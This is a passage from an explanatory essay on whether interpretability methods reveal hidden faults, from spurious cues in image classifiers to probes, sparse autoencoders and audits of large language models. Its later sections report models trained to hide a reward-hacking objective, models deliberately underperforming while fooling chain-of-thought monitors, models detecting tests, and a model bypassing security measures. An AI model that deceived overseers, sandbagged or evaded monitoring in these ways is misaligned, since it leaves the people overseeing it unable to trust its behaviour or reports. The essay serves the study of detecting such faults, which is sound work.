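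Caruana accepts part of this. In the slides for his talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he says the original model is correct for actuarial uses such as health insurance but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The reply also exposes a weakness in the repair, because changing the asthma term corrects the predictions for one group of patients while every other term still reflects the treatment that people received. Strictly speaking, the edited model predicts neither the risk under normal care nor the risk without it.

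However, the philosophical advice would have been hard to follow in the 1990s. The project was meant to help decide whom to admit, and testing on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed that asthmatics rarely died. Data about treatment would have helped only if enough asthmatics had gone without intensive care. A clinical trial could have revealed the mistake, but it might have meant sending asthmatics home. A doctor who reads the rule can object before a trial starts.

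The case therefore supports only the claim that reading a model can lead people with medical knowledge to ask a question that its test score would never prompt. It doesn't show that reading the model is the only way to reach that question, because no second team looked for the fault by other means.

### Wolves, horses and aeroplanes

In the most famous image case, researchers planted the fault themselves. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. People then saw ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. More than a third said they trusted the classifier, and slightly less than half mentioned snow as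 a possible cue. Trust dropped substantially after they saw explanations that highlighted the snow.

This shows that an explanation can confirm a suspicion, but it is weak evidence that explanations reveal mistakes people didn't already suspect, since nearly half the participants had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. The experiment was also small, as Ribeiro and colleagues say, and had the same weakness as the melanoma study, in that everybody saw the explanations second.

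*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault that nobody had planted. The researchers examined two image classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 pictures, a deep neural network and a model that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses very well on the test pictures. The researchers then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels so that the shares add up to the output. The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

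Lapuschkin and colleagues then altered pictures to test the suspicion raised by the heat map. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" output but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". These results confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag.

The two classifiers were trained on the same pictures, but only one relied on the tag. This makes the inference in the pneumonia project less certain than it seemed. A readable model can show that a dangerous pattern exists in the data, but another model trained on the same data may not use it.

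Finding the tag didn't need much luck. If it appears in a share *s* of the pictures, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* randomly chosen pictures is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

which is 89% for ten horse pictures. For a cue that appears in one picture in a hundred, the chance is less than 10%. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a method called SpRAy, which sorts the heat maps for a whole collection into groups of similar ones, so that a person only has to look at the groups. For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures it found four. Two focused on the tag (in upright and in wide pictures), one on horses with riders, and one on hurdles and other signs of riding.

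SpRAy also found a fault that the researchers had missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 types of object. The deep network accepted only square pictures, so a program had padded the edges of the others, and the network was recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is probably the clearest example of discovery among the image cases, since the fault was real, unsuspected and invisible in the test score.

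At least one discovery in the same study could have been made without a heat map. A network that played a pinball video game learned to score endlessly by nudging the table, and its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. A person watching the game could have seen that the flippers weren't doing anything.

### Heat maps that don't depend on the model

Heat maps may be less reliable than these successes suggest. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a heat map used to find faults should change too. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network was random.

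Some other maps changed in ways that people would struggle to see. For example, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised. But its ranking of the pixels, from most in favour of the answer to most against it, stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise the labels. The networks got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits. The maps that failed these tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

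*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the task. In a picture of one bird, almost any method will highlight the bird, whether or not the network has learned anything. The paper tested pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the answer. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. So failing the original test doesn't prove a method useless. But highlighting the correct object in a task designed to have one is much easier than revealing a cue that nobody expects.

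### Can people find a planted fault?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether heat maps help people reject a bad model. They trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The heat maps did put weight on the background.

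In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on a spurious cue. Most participants noticed that the heat maps weren't highlighting what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers note that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

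Heat maps from two methods partly helped here, but the conditions were favourable because a bamboo forest fills most of the picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tried smaller and subtler cues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training data, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images.

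They checked that each cue had worked by adding it to images that the model put in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the cue's class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10% for every cue. They then measured how closely each heat map resembled a perfect map of the cue, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. All the images in the comparison below contain the tag.

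| Heat map method | Hands, model uses the tag | Hands, model ignores the tag | Dogs, model uses the tag | Dogs, model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heat maps for the dog pictures highlighted the tag about as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model depended on it. An engineer who saw such a map would have good reason to test the tag but couldn't conclude that anything was wrong. The maps failed on the blurred background even for models that relied on it, scoring at most 0.35 on any task.

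Another method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user supplies through example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone thought to test for them, and it gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly.

The same work includes a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and the researchers told one randomly chosen group that there might be spurious cues. These are the median ratings for a faulty model.

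| What people saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for. That is a little too harsh, since every explanation lowered the faulty model's rating by a point even without a warning. But the influential training images also lowered a sound model's rating by a point when people had no warning, so some of the drop may be general doubt. Their conclusion also fits the earlier finding that heat maps gave clinicians no clear protection from deliberately biased models.

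An engineer may never look at an image that contains the cue, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of faulty and sound models on images without it. They concluded that the maps gave no sign of the fault. But their numbers are harder to interpret, because for three of the four methods the two sets of maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for the same problem and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. However, an engineer who has only the faulty model can't compare its heat maps with those of a sound one.

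### Looking for faults from the outside

A team without explanations can search for faults in two obvious ways. It can calculate accuracy separately for different kinds of cases (subgroup analysis), or it can alter the inputs and see how the output changes (stress testing). Each method would have worked better on some of the real faults described above than on others.

| Fault | Would accuracy by subgroup show it? | Would altering the input show it? |
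|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers predicted risk | No, because asthmatics really did die less often | Yes, by switching asthma on and off |
| Source tag means "horse" | Probably, by comparing horse pictures with and without the tag | Yes, by adding or removing the tag |
| Blue padding means "aeroplane" | Perhaps, by comparing pictures with different padding | Yes, by changing the padding |

Subgroup analysis misses the asthma problem because the model's predictions for asthmatics are accurate. The harm would arise if a hospital acted on those predictions, and splitting the existing data into subgroups cannot reveal that. Someone with enough medical knowledge to recognize the danger has to see that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

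Altering the inputs would probably have revealed the asthma error even without a readable model. The pneumonia data have only 46 inputs, so a team could change each in turn and plot the effect on a neural network's predictions. The plots would be less exact than the additive model's graphs, because the effect of one input may depend on others. For a small model of this type, it isn't clear that interpretability finds much that patient testing would miss.

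Pictures are different because nobody can tell from a list of a million pixels what to change. Routine changes such as cropping or new padding might have caught the aeroplane fault by chance, but few people would think to paste a source tag onto a picture of a car. A heat map is more useful here because it narrows the search, even if it often highlights something harmless. An engineer can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes by removing the highlighted part of the picture.

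None of these experiments compared the two approaches fairly. In the 2022 study, the people who saw only predictions most resembled an outside team, but they couldn't alter the pictures or choose which ones to test.

### Automating the search

Recent work uses language models to suggest which cues a classifier may be relying on. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the parts of each recording that explain a classifier's decision and have several audio-language models describe them. Another language model then looks for concepts that recur. In datasets where the researchers controlled which sounds occurred together, this revealed, for example, that a classifier was using laughter to recognise applause. They report that the approach is reliable. It avoids one of the main criticisms of the older methods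 because nobody has to guess the cue beforehand, though the tests still used correlations that the researchers had arranged.

*UNMASK* (2026) uses no explanations at the start. It follows the outside team's method, but a language model supplies the ideas. The model reads batches of training texts with the labels removed and proposes superficial patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text. A second language model later edits texts so that researchers can check whether the classifier depends on the pattern.

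Both methods can find only what a language model can put into words. Laughter is easy to name, but a faint hum from one brand of microphone might not be, just as the heat maps failed with the blurred background. *UNMASK* also needs the training texts, which an outside auditor may not have. The audio method relies on explanations to pick out the right moments of the recording, so an unfaithful explanation could cause errors in every later step.

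Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, the older automatic approach, on scarce data. They used it to sort images by whether a spurious cue was present, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the pattern. They also compared ways of repairing a model once somebody has found the cue. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered copies of the training images to break the link between the cue and the answer.

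Many of the other repair methods require knowing which training images contain the cue, and people rarely have that information. Even choosing between repaired models was unreliable, because so few validation images broke the pattern. In the hospital example, a validation set of 100 images would include about four where the printed label and the disease don't match, which is too few to tell a properly repaired model from one that scored well by chance.

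## Can interpretability find hidden faults in large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A team could check the pneumonia model by changing each of its 46 inputs in turn, but a language model has too many possible inputs to check this way. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible requests of 20 tokens. Testers can only try a tiny sample and hope that it resembles what users will ask.

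Random tests easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million requests, 100,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it. A service that answers ten million requests a day would produce that fault about ten times daily.

A model that can tell when somebody is testing it might behave well only during tests. In that case, *q* is zero in every test, and more tests would not help. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, compares such testing with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answer may be useful, but nobody should rely on it.

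People who share this worry hope that a deceptive model's internal activity would be harder to disguise than its answers. This is probably the strongest safety argument for interpretability, because even unlimited testing might not expose such a model.

### Probes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier that reads those numbers. To build one that detects harmful requests, researchers collect requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, run the model on them, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

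$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations and *p* is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The probe leaves the model unchanged and takes very little compute to run.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe like this on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. Some requests included jailbreaks, instructions designed to get round a model's refusals. They tested the probe on 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Its AUC was above 0.999, so it almost always ranked a harmful request above a harmless one.

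Even a probe this good can raise many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 99% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only one flag in eleven is correct. That may be acceptable if a slower, more careful check follows, since it has to cover only about 1,100 requests.

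The bigger limitation is that probes need labelled examples, and nobody has these for a fault that nobody suspects. Labels may also be impossible to get for some suspected faults. Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of a model whose answers might match either what it represents internally as true or what the user already believes. The answers are the same whenever the user is right, so testers could tell the two cases apart only on questions that users get wrong. On the hardest questions, the testers may be wrong too.

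### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would reveal a model's concepts without labels. Researchers can't read the concepts from individual neurons, because most neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas. Amodei explains that a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which is known as superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first. It has a very wide middle layer, and its training allows only a few units there to be active at once. In a common version,

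$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, *f* is the activity of the middle layer and *ĥ* is the copy. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy and the second penalises activity in the middle layer. Each unit in that layer is called a "feature". To find out what a feature means, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and often have a language model write a description. Amodei says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

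Smith and colleagues found that the best of these features, used alone, did worse than the ordinary probe. Probes with five or more features nearly matched it on familiar data but transferred less well to the new requests. Smith and colleagues had expected the features to make better probes, because harmful intent seemed likely to combine a few simple concepts, such as danger and violence, and a probe that used only a few features should have been less likely to pick up spurious cues.

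The autoencoder also lost information, since an ordinary probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests with its copy of the activations than with the originals. The team decided to make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement, though they sometimes did better on individual datasets. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research in which ordinary probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour, and work at Anthropic in which sparse autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

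The DeepMind team did find the features useful for checking their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. The team isn't sure it would have noticed the question marks without the features, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods found spurious cues about as well.

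Marks thinks the main experiment was a poor test because even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not yield probes that transfer better. He also doesn't count a probe used only as a classifier as interpretability, because using it that way reveals nothing about how the model works. If he is right, the success of probes suggests that developers can do some useful monitoring without understanding the model. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind work, replied that people do need to detect harmful intent, and that such a clear gap suggests the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

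Marks sees more promise in repairing a model when the right labels are missing. He and his colleagues took a classifier that relied on gender when reading people's biographies and removed its gender-related features, without needing data that separated gender from the correct answer. Deleting gendered words from the text also turned out to work well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is less confident that the method will work on harder ones, but he still thinks the reasoning behind it is sound.

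### An audit with a planted objective

Researchers can test whether interpretability finds hidden faults by planting one in a model and asking people to look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways the developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

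Amodei says that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for passages by their meaning, was a good alternative in this game. He concluded that people can understand a model's training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. An auditor who has the training data may therefore not need the features, and an outside auditor of a commercial model may well have neither. Four teams are too few to estimate how much each kind of access contributed.

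### Replacing the human teams with an AI agent

Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used a language model as the investigator. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total.

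The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model and sometimes had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
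| Chat, and a helper model that had the suspect continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the suspect write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that chose how the suspect's answers began | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that altered activations to make the suspect more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only text. The honesty tool did harm because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

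Five tools read or altered activations, including sparse autoencoders. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

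This is a discouraging pattern, because people want these tools most for models that hide their faults well.

However, the comparison may be somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. The three winning tools came with a helper that wrote many varied prompts and took hints from the agent. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat. The autoencoder tool showed features from 50 general prompts that the researchers had fixed in advance. A version that tried new prompts based on what the agent had learned might do better.

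Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 investigations with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with the autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. Two of the text-only tools succeeded in 15 of the 16.

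In another case, the features gave the agent an accurate clue, but the agent did not reach the right hypothesis. A model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests had active features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found similar failures with text-based tools.

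Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. Brief training on one behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of a model, whereas a fault that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out. On the other hand, tools that use only text have failed elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

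Guo and colleagues applied their method for estimating the value of an explanation, described earlier, to a smaller audit. They trained one model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. Another language model, standing in for a human judge, received a prompt and a continuation from one of these models, and had to identify which type of model had written it. Sometimes the judge also received descriptions of the most active features from a sparse autoencoder.

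| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 points | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 points | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 points | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 4 points | 3 to 5 |

Guo and colleagues calculated that three features already contained nearly all the useful information, so a perfect judge would have gained almost nothing from the fourth and fifth. The real judge still improved when it was given them, which suggests that it was using the information badly. The experiment also told the judge what to look for, so a four-point gain on a question about toxicity doesn't show that the features would have led anyone to suspect toxicity unprompted.

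### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can have a second model read this text and flag signs of bad intent. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned about the agents' motives from such records. According to a summary by the firm Winsome Marketing, OpenAI tested the approach with 13 evaluations and found that monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions.

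The approach works only to the extent that the reasoning is faithful to what the model computed. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness with multiple-choice questions that sometimes included a hint about the answer. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint almost certainly influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

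One reply is that we would expect written reasoning to leave things out in exactly these cases, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Nanda argues that on tasks at the limit of its ability, a model probably needs the text to store intermediate steps, so important information is more likely to appear there. Carrying out a complicated plan to sabotage a developer's code would be such a task, but giving a few wrong answers on purpose would not. A model with 32 billion parameters has already underperformed deliberately while writing reasoning that fooled a monitor. The harder a model tries to hide what it is doing, the less successfully it underperforms, but more capable models are better at both hiding and underperforming.

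OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and says that auditors need techniques beyond reading that reasoning.

Future models might also do much of their reasoning in activations that people can't read as text. This would strengthen the case for interpretability, because probes and sparse autoencoders don't depend on what the model writes. But researchers have developed and tested these tools mainly with models that reason in words, and we don't know how well they would work on future models like these.

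### What developers have used it for

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a large-scale use of sparse autoencoders. According to *Section 4b*, from a set of notes on the card, Anthropic picked out features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking, distress and awareness of being tested. A program then sampled the model's activity during training and looked for unusually high values. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, the program flagged transcripts in which a feature reached its 99th percentile, which revealed episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security measures.

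In one flagged episode, the model couldn't delete some files and proposed emptying them instead. A feature that Anthropic had labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active on words such as "dishonest". The label describes the kind of text that activates the feature and doesn't show that the model felt guilty. The example is also less impressive because anyone reading the transcript could have seen the word "dishonest". Features could still be an efficient way to choose which transcripts to review, but Anthropic would have to compare them with a language model reading the same transcripts to find out whether they work better.

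Anthropic also used internal tools to deal with models that recognise tests. Researchers can collect the activations from prompts that look like tests and from prompts that look like ordinary use, and take the difference between the two averages. If *v* is this difference, they can then subtract some multiple of it while the model is running:

$$h'=h-\alpha v$$

When Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6, the model stopped mentioning that it was in a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites similar work on Claude Sonnet, where this simple technique worked better than complicated ones.

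This seems more promising than searching for deception directly, because it could make ordinary tests more informative. If the model behaves worse after researchers change its activations, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on knowing about the test. But a model that no longer mentions the test may still detect it. Changing the activations may also damage the model's behaviour in other ways, so researchers should check whether random changes of the same size also make it behave badly.

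It is harder to show that interpretability changed a decision. Good evidence would be a case where a developer delayed a release or retrained a model because of something in the model's activations, and would not have done so based on the transcripts alone. None of the findings above is evidence of that kind, although they may have influenced how Anthropic trained and tested its models.

### How reliable could it become?

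Amodei wants a kind of brain scan for AI with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. He considered the work urgent because he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable to deploy them without understanding them. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

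Amodei asks other companies to spend more on interpretability research and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also favours restrictions on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two would give interpretability time to catch up. But he thinks it is too early to require scans by law, since nobody yet knows what the law should specify. He acknowledges a commercial interest, as Anthropic hopes to sell interpretability to industries that need to explain their decisions.

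A month later, Nanda (2025) argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to reliably protect against AI systems far more intelligent than people. He had once believed that interpretability could do so. His main complaint is that people judge the two approaches by different standards. They correctly point out that a deceptive model could fool any behavioural test, but they pay less attention to errors in interpretability tools, which would be a problem even if models never tried to hide anything.

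Nanda particularly doubts that anybody could prove that a model contains no deception. Researchers would learn something definite by finding a mechanism for deceiving people, but they could also miss one that exists. Even understanding 99% of a model might not be enough, since the deception could be in the other 1%. One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Nanda answered that, with today's methods, that part could still contain a lot that people don't really understand, for example in the exact strength of each feature. Another commenter doubted that any existing explanation accounts for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers have studied.

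Some commenters made a better argument for examining a model's internals. Developers work hard to make a model's answers sound friendly and honest but do much less to shape its activations, so a commercial model's activations may be more informative than its answers. *AuditBench* partly tests this argument, because its stronger training against confession also shapes the models' answers. The internal tools did worse than plain chat on the models trained this way. But developers shape a commercial model's answers much more heavily and for longer, so the argument could still be right.

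Nanda still wants people to work on interpretability, as one of several imperfect defences. A weak method can be valuable if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a probe misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of dangerous models get past both. If every model that gets past the tests also gets past the probe, the figure stays at 20%. An interpretability tool should therefore be judged mainly by whether it catches what other methods miss, and *AuditBench* has little evidence that sparse autoencoders do. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, and the interviewer, Wiblin, said that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

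The two men disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda later corrected his essay because Amodei had not claimed that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception, and he admits that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. The practical difference is in how much confidence a clean result could justify. If a share *π* of models have a hidden objective, and an audit detects a share *d* of them without false alarms, the chance that a model has one despite passing the audit is

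$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded 58% of the time. If an audit with that success rate found nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective would fall from 10% to 4.5%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22%, which would lower the chance only to 8%. To lower it to one in a thousand, an audit would have to catch about 99.1% of hidden objectives, including those in models that behave in ways that evade detection.

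## Does understanding a model show what causes what in the world?

If researchers switch off part of a language model and it stops refusing harmful requests, they have learned something about what caused its refusals. But a doctor or economist who studies a model usually wants to know about causes outside it, such as what makes people ill or unable to repay a loan. People easily confuse the two kinds of cause because the same words can describe either. For example, "debt matters more than income" could mean that debt has a bigger effect on the score a lender's model gives, or on whether borrowers repay.

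An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose smoking stains people's fingers and damages their lungs, but the stains themselves are harmless. Let Z be how much a person smokes compared with the average, scaled so that its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1. Lung damage is Y = 2Z. Staining is X = Z + E, where E is independent noise with a variance of 1, because some people scrub their hands more than others. A researcher who has data only on staining and lung damage fits a straight line with the slope

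$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\frac{2}{1+1}=1$$

The model's predicted lung damage equals the amount of staining. The model accounts for half the variance in lung damage and is very easy to understand. The staining figure causes the model's output, since entering a figure one unit higher raises the prediction by one. But removing the stains does not reduce lung damage, so the slope is not the effect of staining on lung damage.

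Smoking is a confounder here. If the researcher adds it to the model, the weight on staining falls to zero and smoking gets its true weight of 2. But this works only if the researcher measures smoking accurately. If people misreport their smoking with an independent error whose variance is 1, staining keeps a weight of 2/3. If the error variance is 1/4, staining keeps a weight of 1/3. A researcher who has "controlled for smoking" could therefore still conclude that stains harm the lungs.

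More data on staining and lung damage wouldn't help either. In another world, stains could harm the lungs, with Y equal to X plus independent noise with a variance of 2. If all the variables are normally distributed, both worlds produce the same pattern of data, and training produces the same model. Nobody can tell by inspecting the model which world it came from, although scrubbing would protect people's lungs only in the second.

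### Vaccination and flu

A causal reading can even give the wrong direction for an effect. The invented figures below show how this can happen in Lipton's vaccination example if frail people are more likely both to catch flu and to get vaccinated.

| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Frail people | 96 of 800 (12%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Healthy people | 6 of 200 (3%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
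| Everyone | 102 of 1,000 (10.2%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

A model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a positive weight, because vaccinated people in the data catch flu more often. A model that also includes frailty gives vaccination a negative weight. Both models describe the data correctly. To decide which one shows the vaccine's effect, people need to know that frailty leads to vaccination and that vaccination does not make people frail.

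### When a causal reading is justified

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. E[Y | X = 1] is the average outcome among people who have X = 1. E[Y | do(X = 1)] is the average outcome if somebody sets X to 1 for everyone. In the smoking example, people with a staining level of 1 have an average lung damage of 1. But if somebody painted everyone's fingers to that level, the average lung damage would stay at 0.

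It is sometimes possible to calculate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Let X_S be the input of interest and X_C the other inputs. Pearl's back-door adjustment formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S=x_S,\,X_C=x_C]\,dP(x_C)$$

It takes the average outcome at each value of the other inputs and weights it by how common that value is in the whole population. In the flu example, half the people are frail. If everyone got vaccinated, 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 3% = 7.5% would catch flu. If nobody got vaccinated, 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% would. The vaccine therefore prevents five cases per hundred people, even though the vaccinated catch flu more often.

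The partial dependence plot, a common way to visualise a black box, uses almost the same calculation. For a model *g*, it shows

$$g_S(x_S)=\int g(x_S,x_C)\,dP(x_C)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(x_S,x_{iC})$$

To make a partial dependence plot for vaccination, an analyst sets everyone's vaccination status in the data to "yes", leaves their other inputs unchanged, and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this with "no". Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this calculation matches Pearl's back-door adjustment formula if the model gives the true average outcome for each combination of inputs. The plot then shows a causal effect, so long as the other inputs satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion.

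The criterion requires that none of the other inputs is an effect of X_S, and that together they block every "back-door path" between X_S and the outcome. A back-door path is a chain of causal links that begins with an arrow pointing into X_S. Frailty creates such a path because it leads to both vaccination and flu, and including frailty in the model blocks the path.

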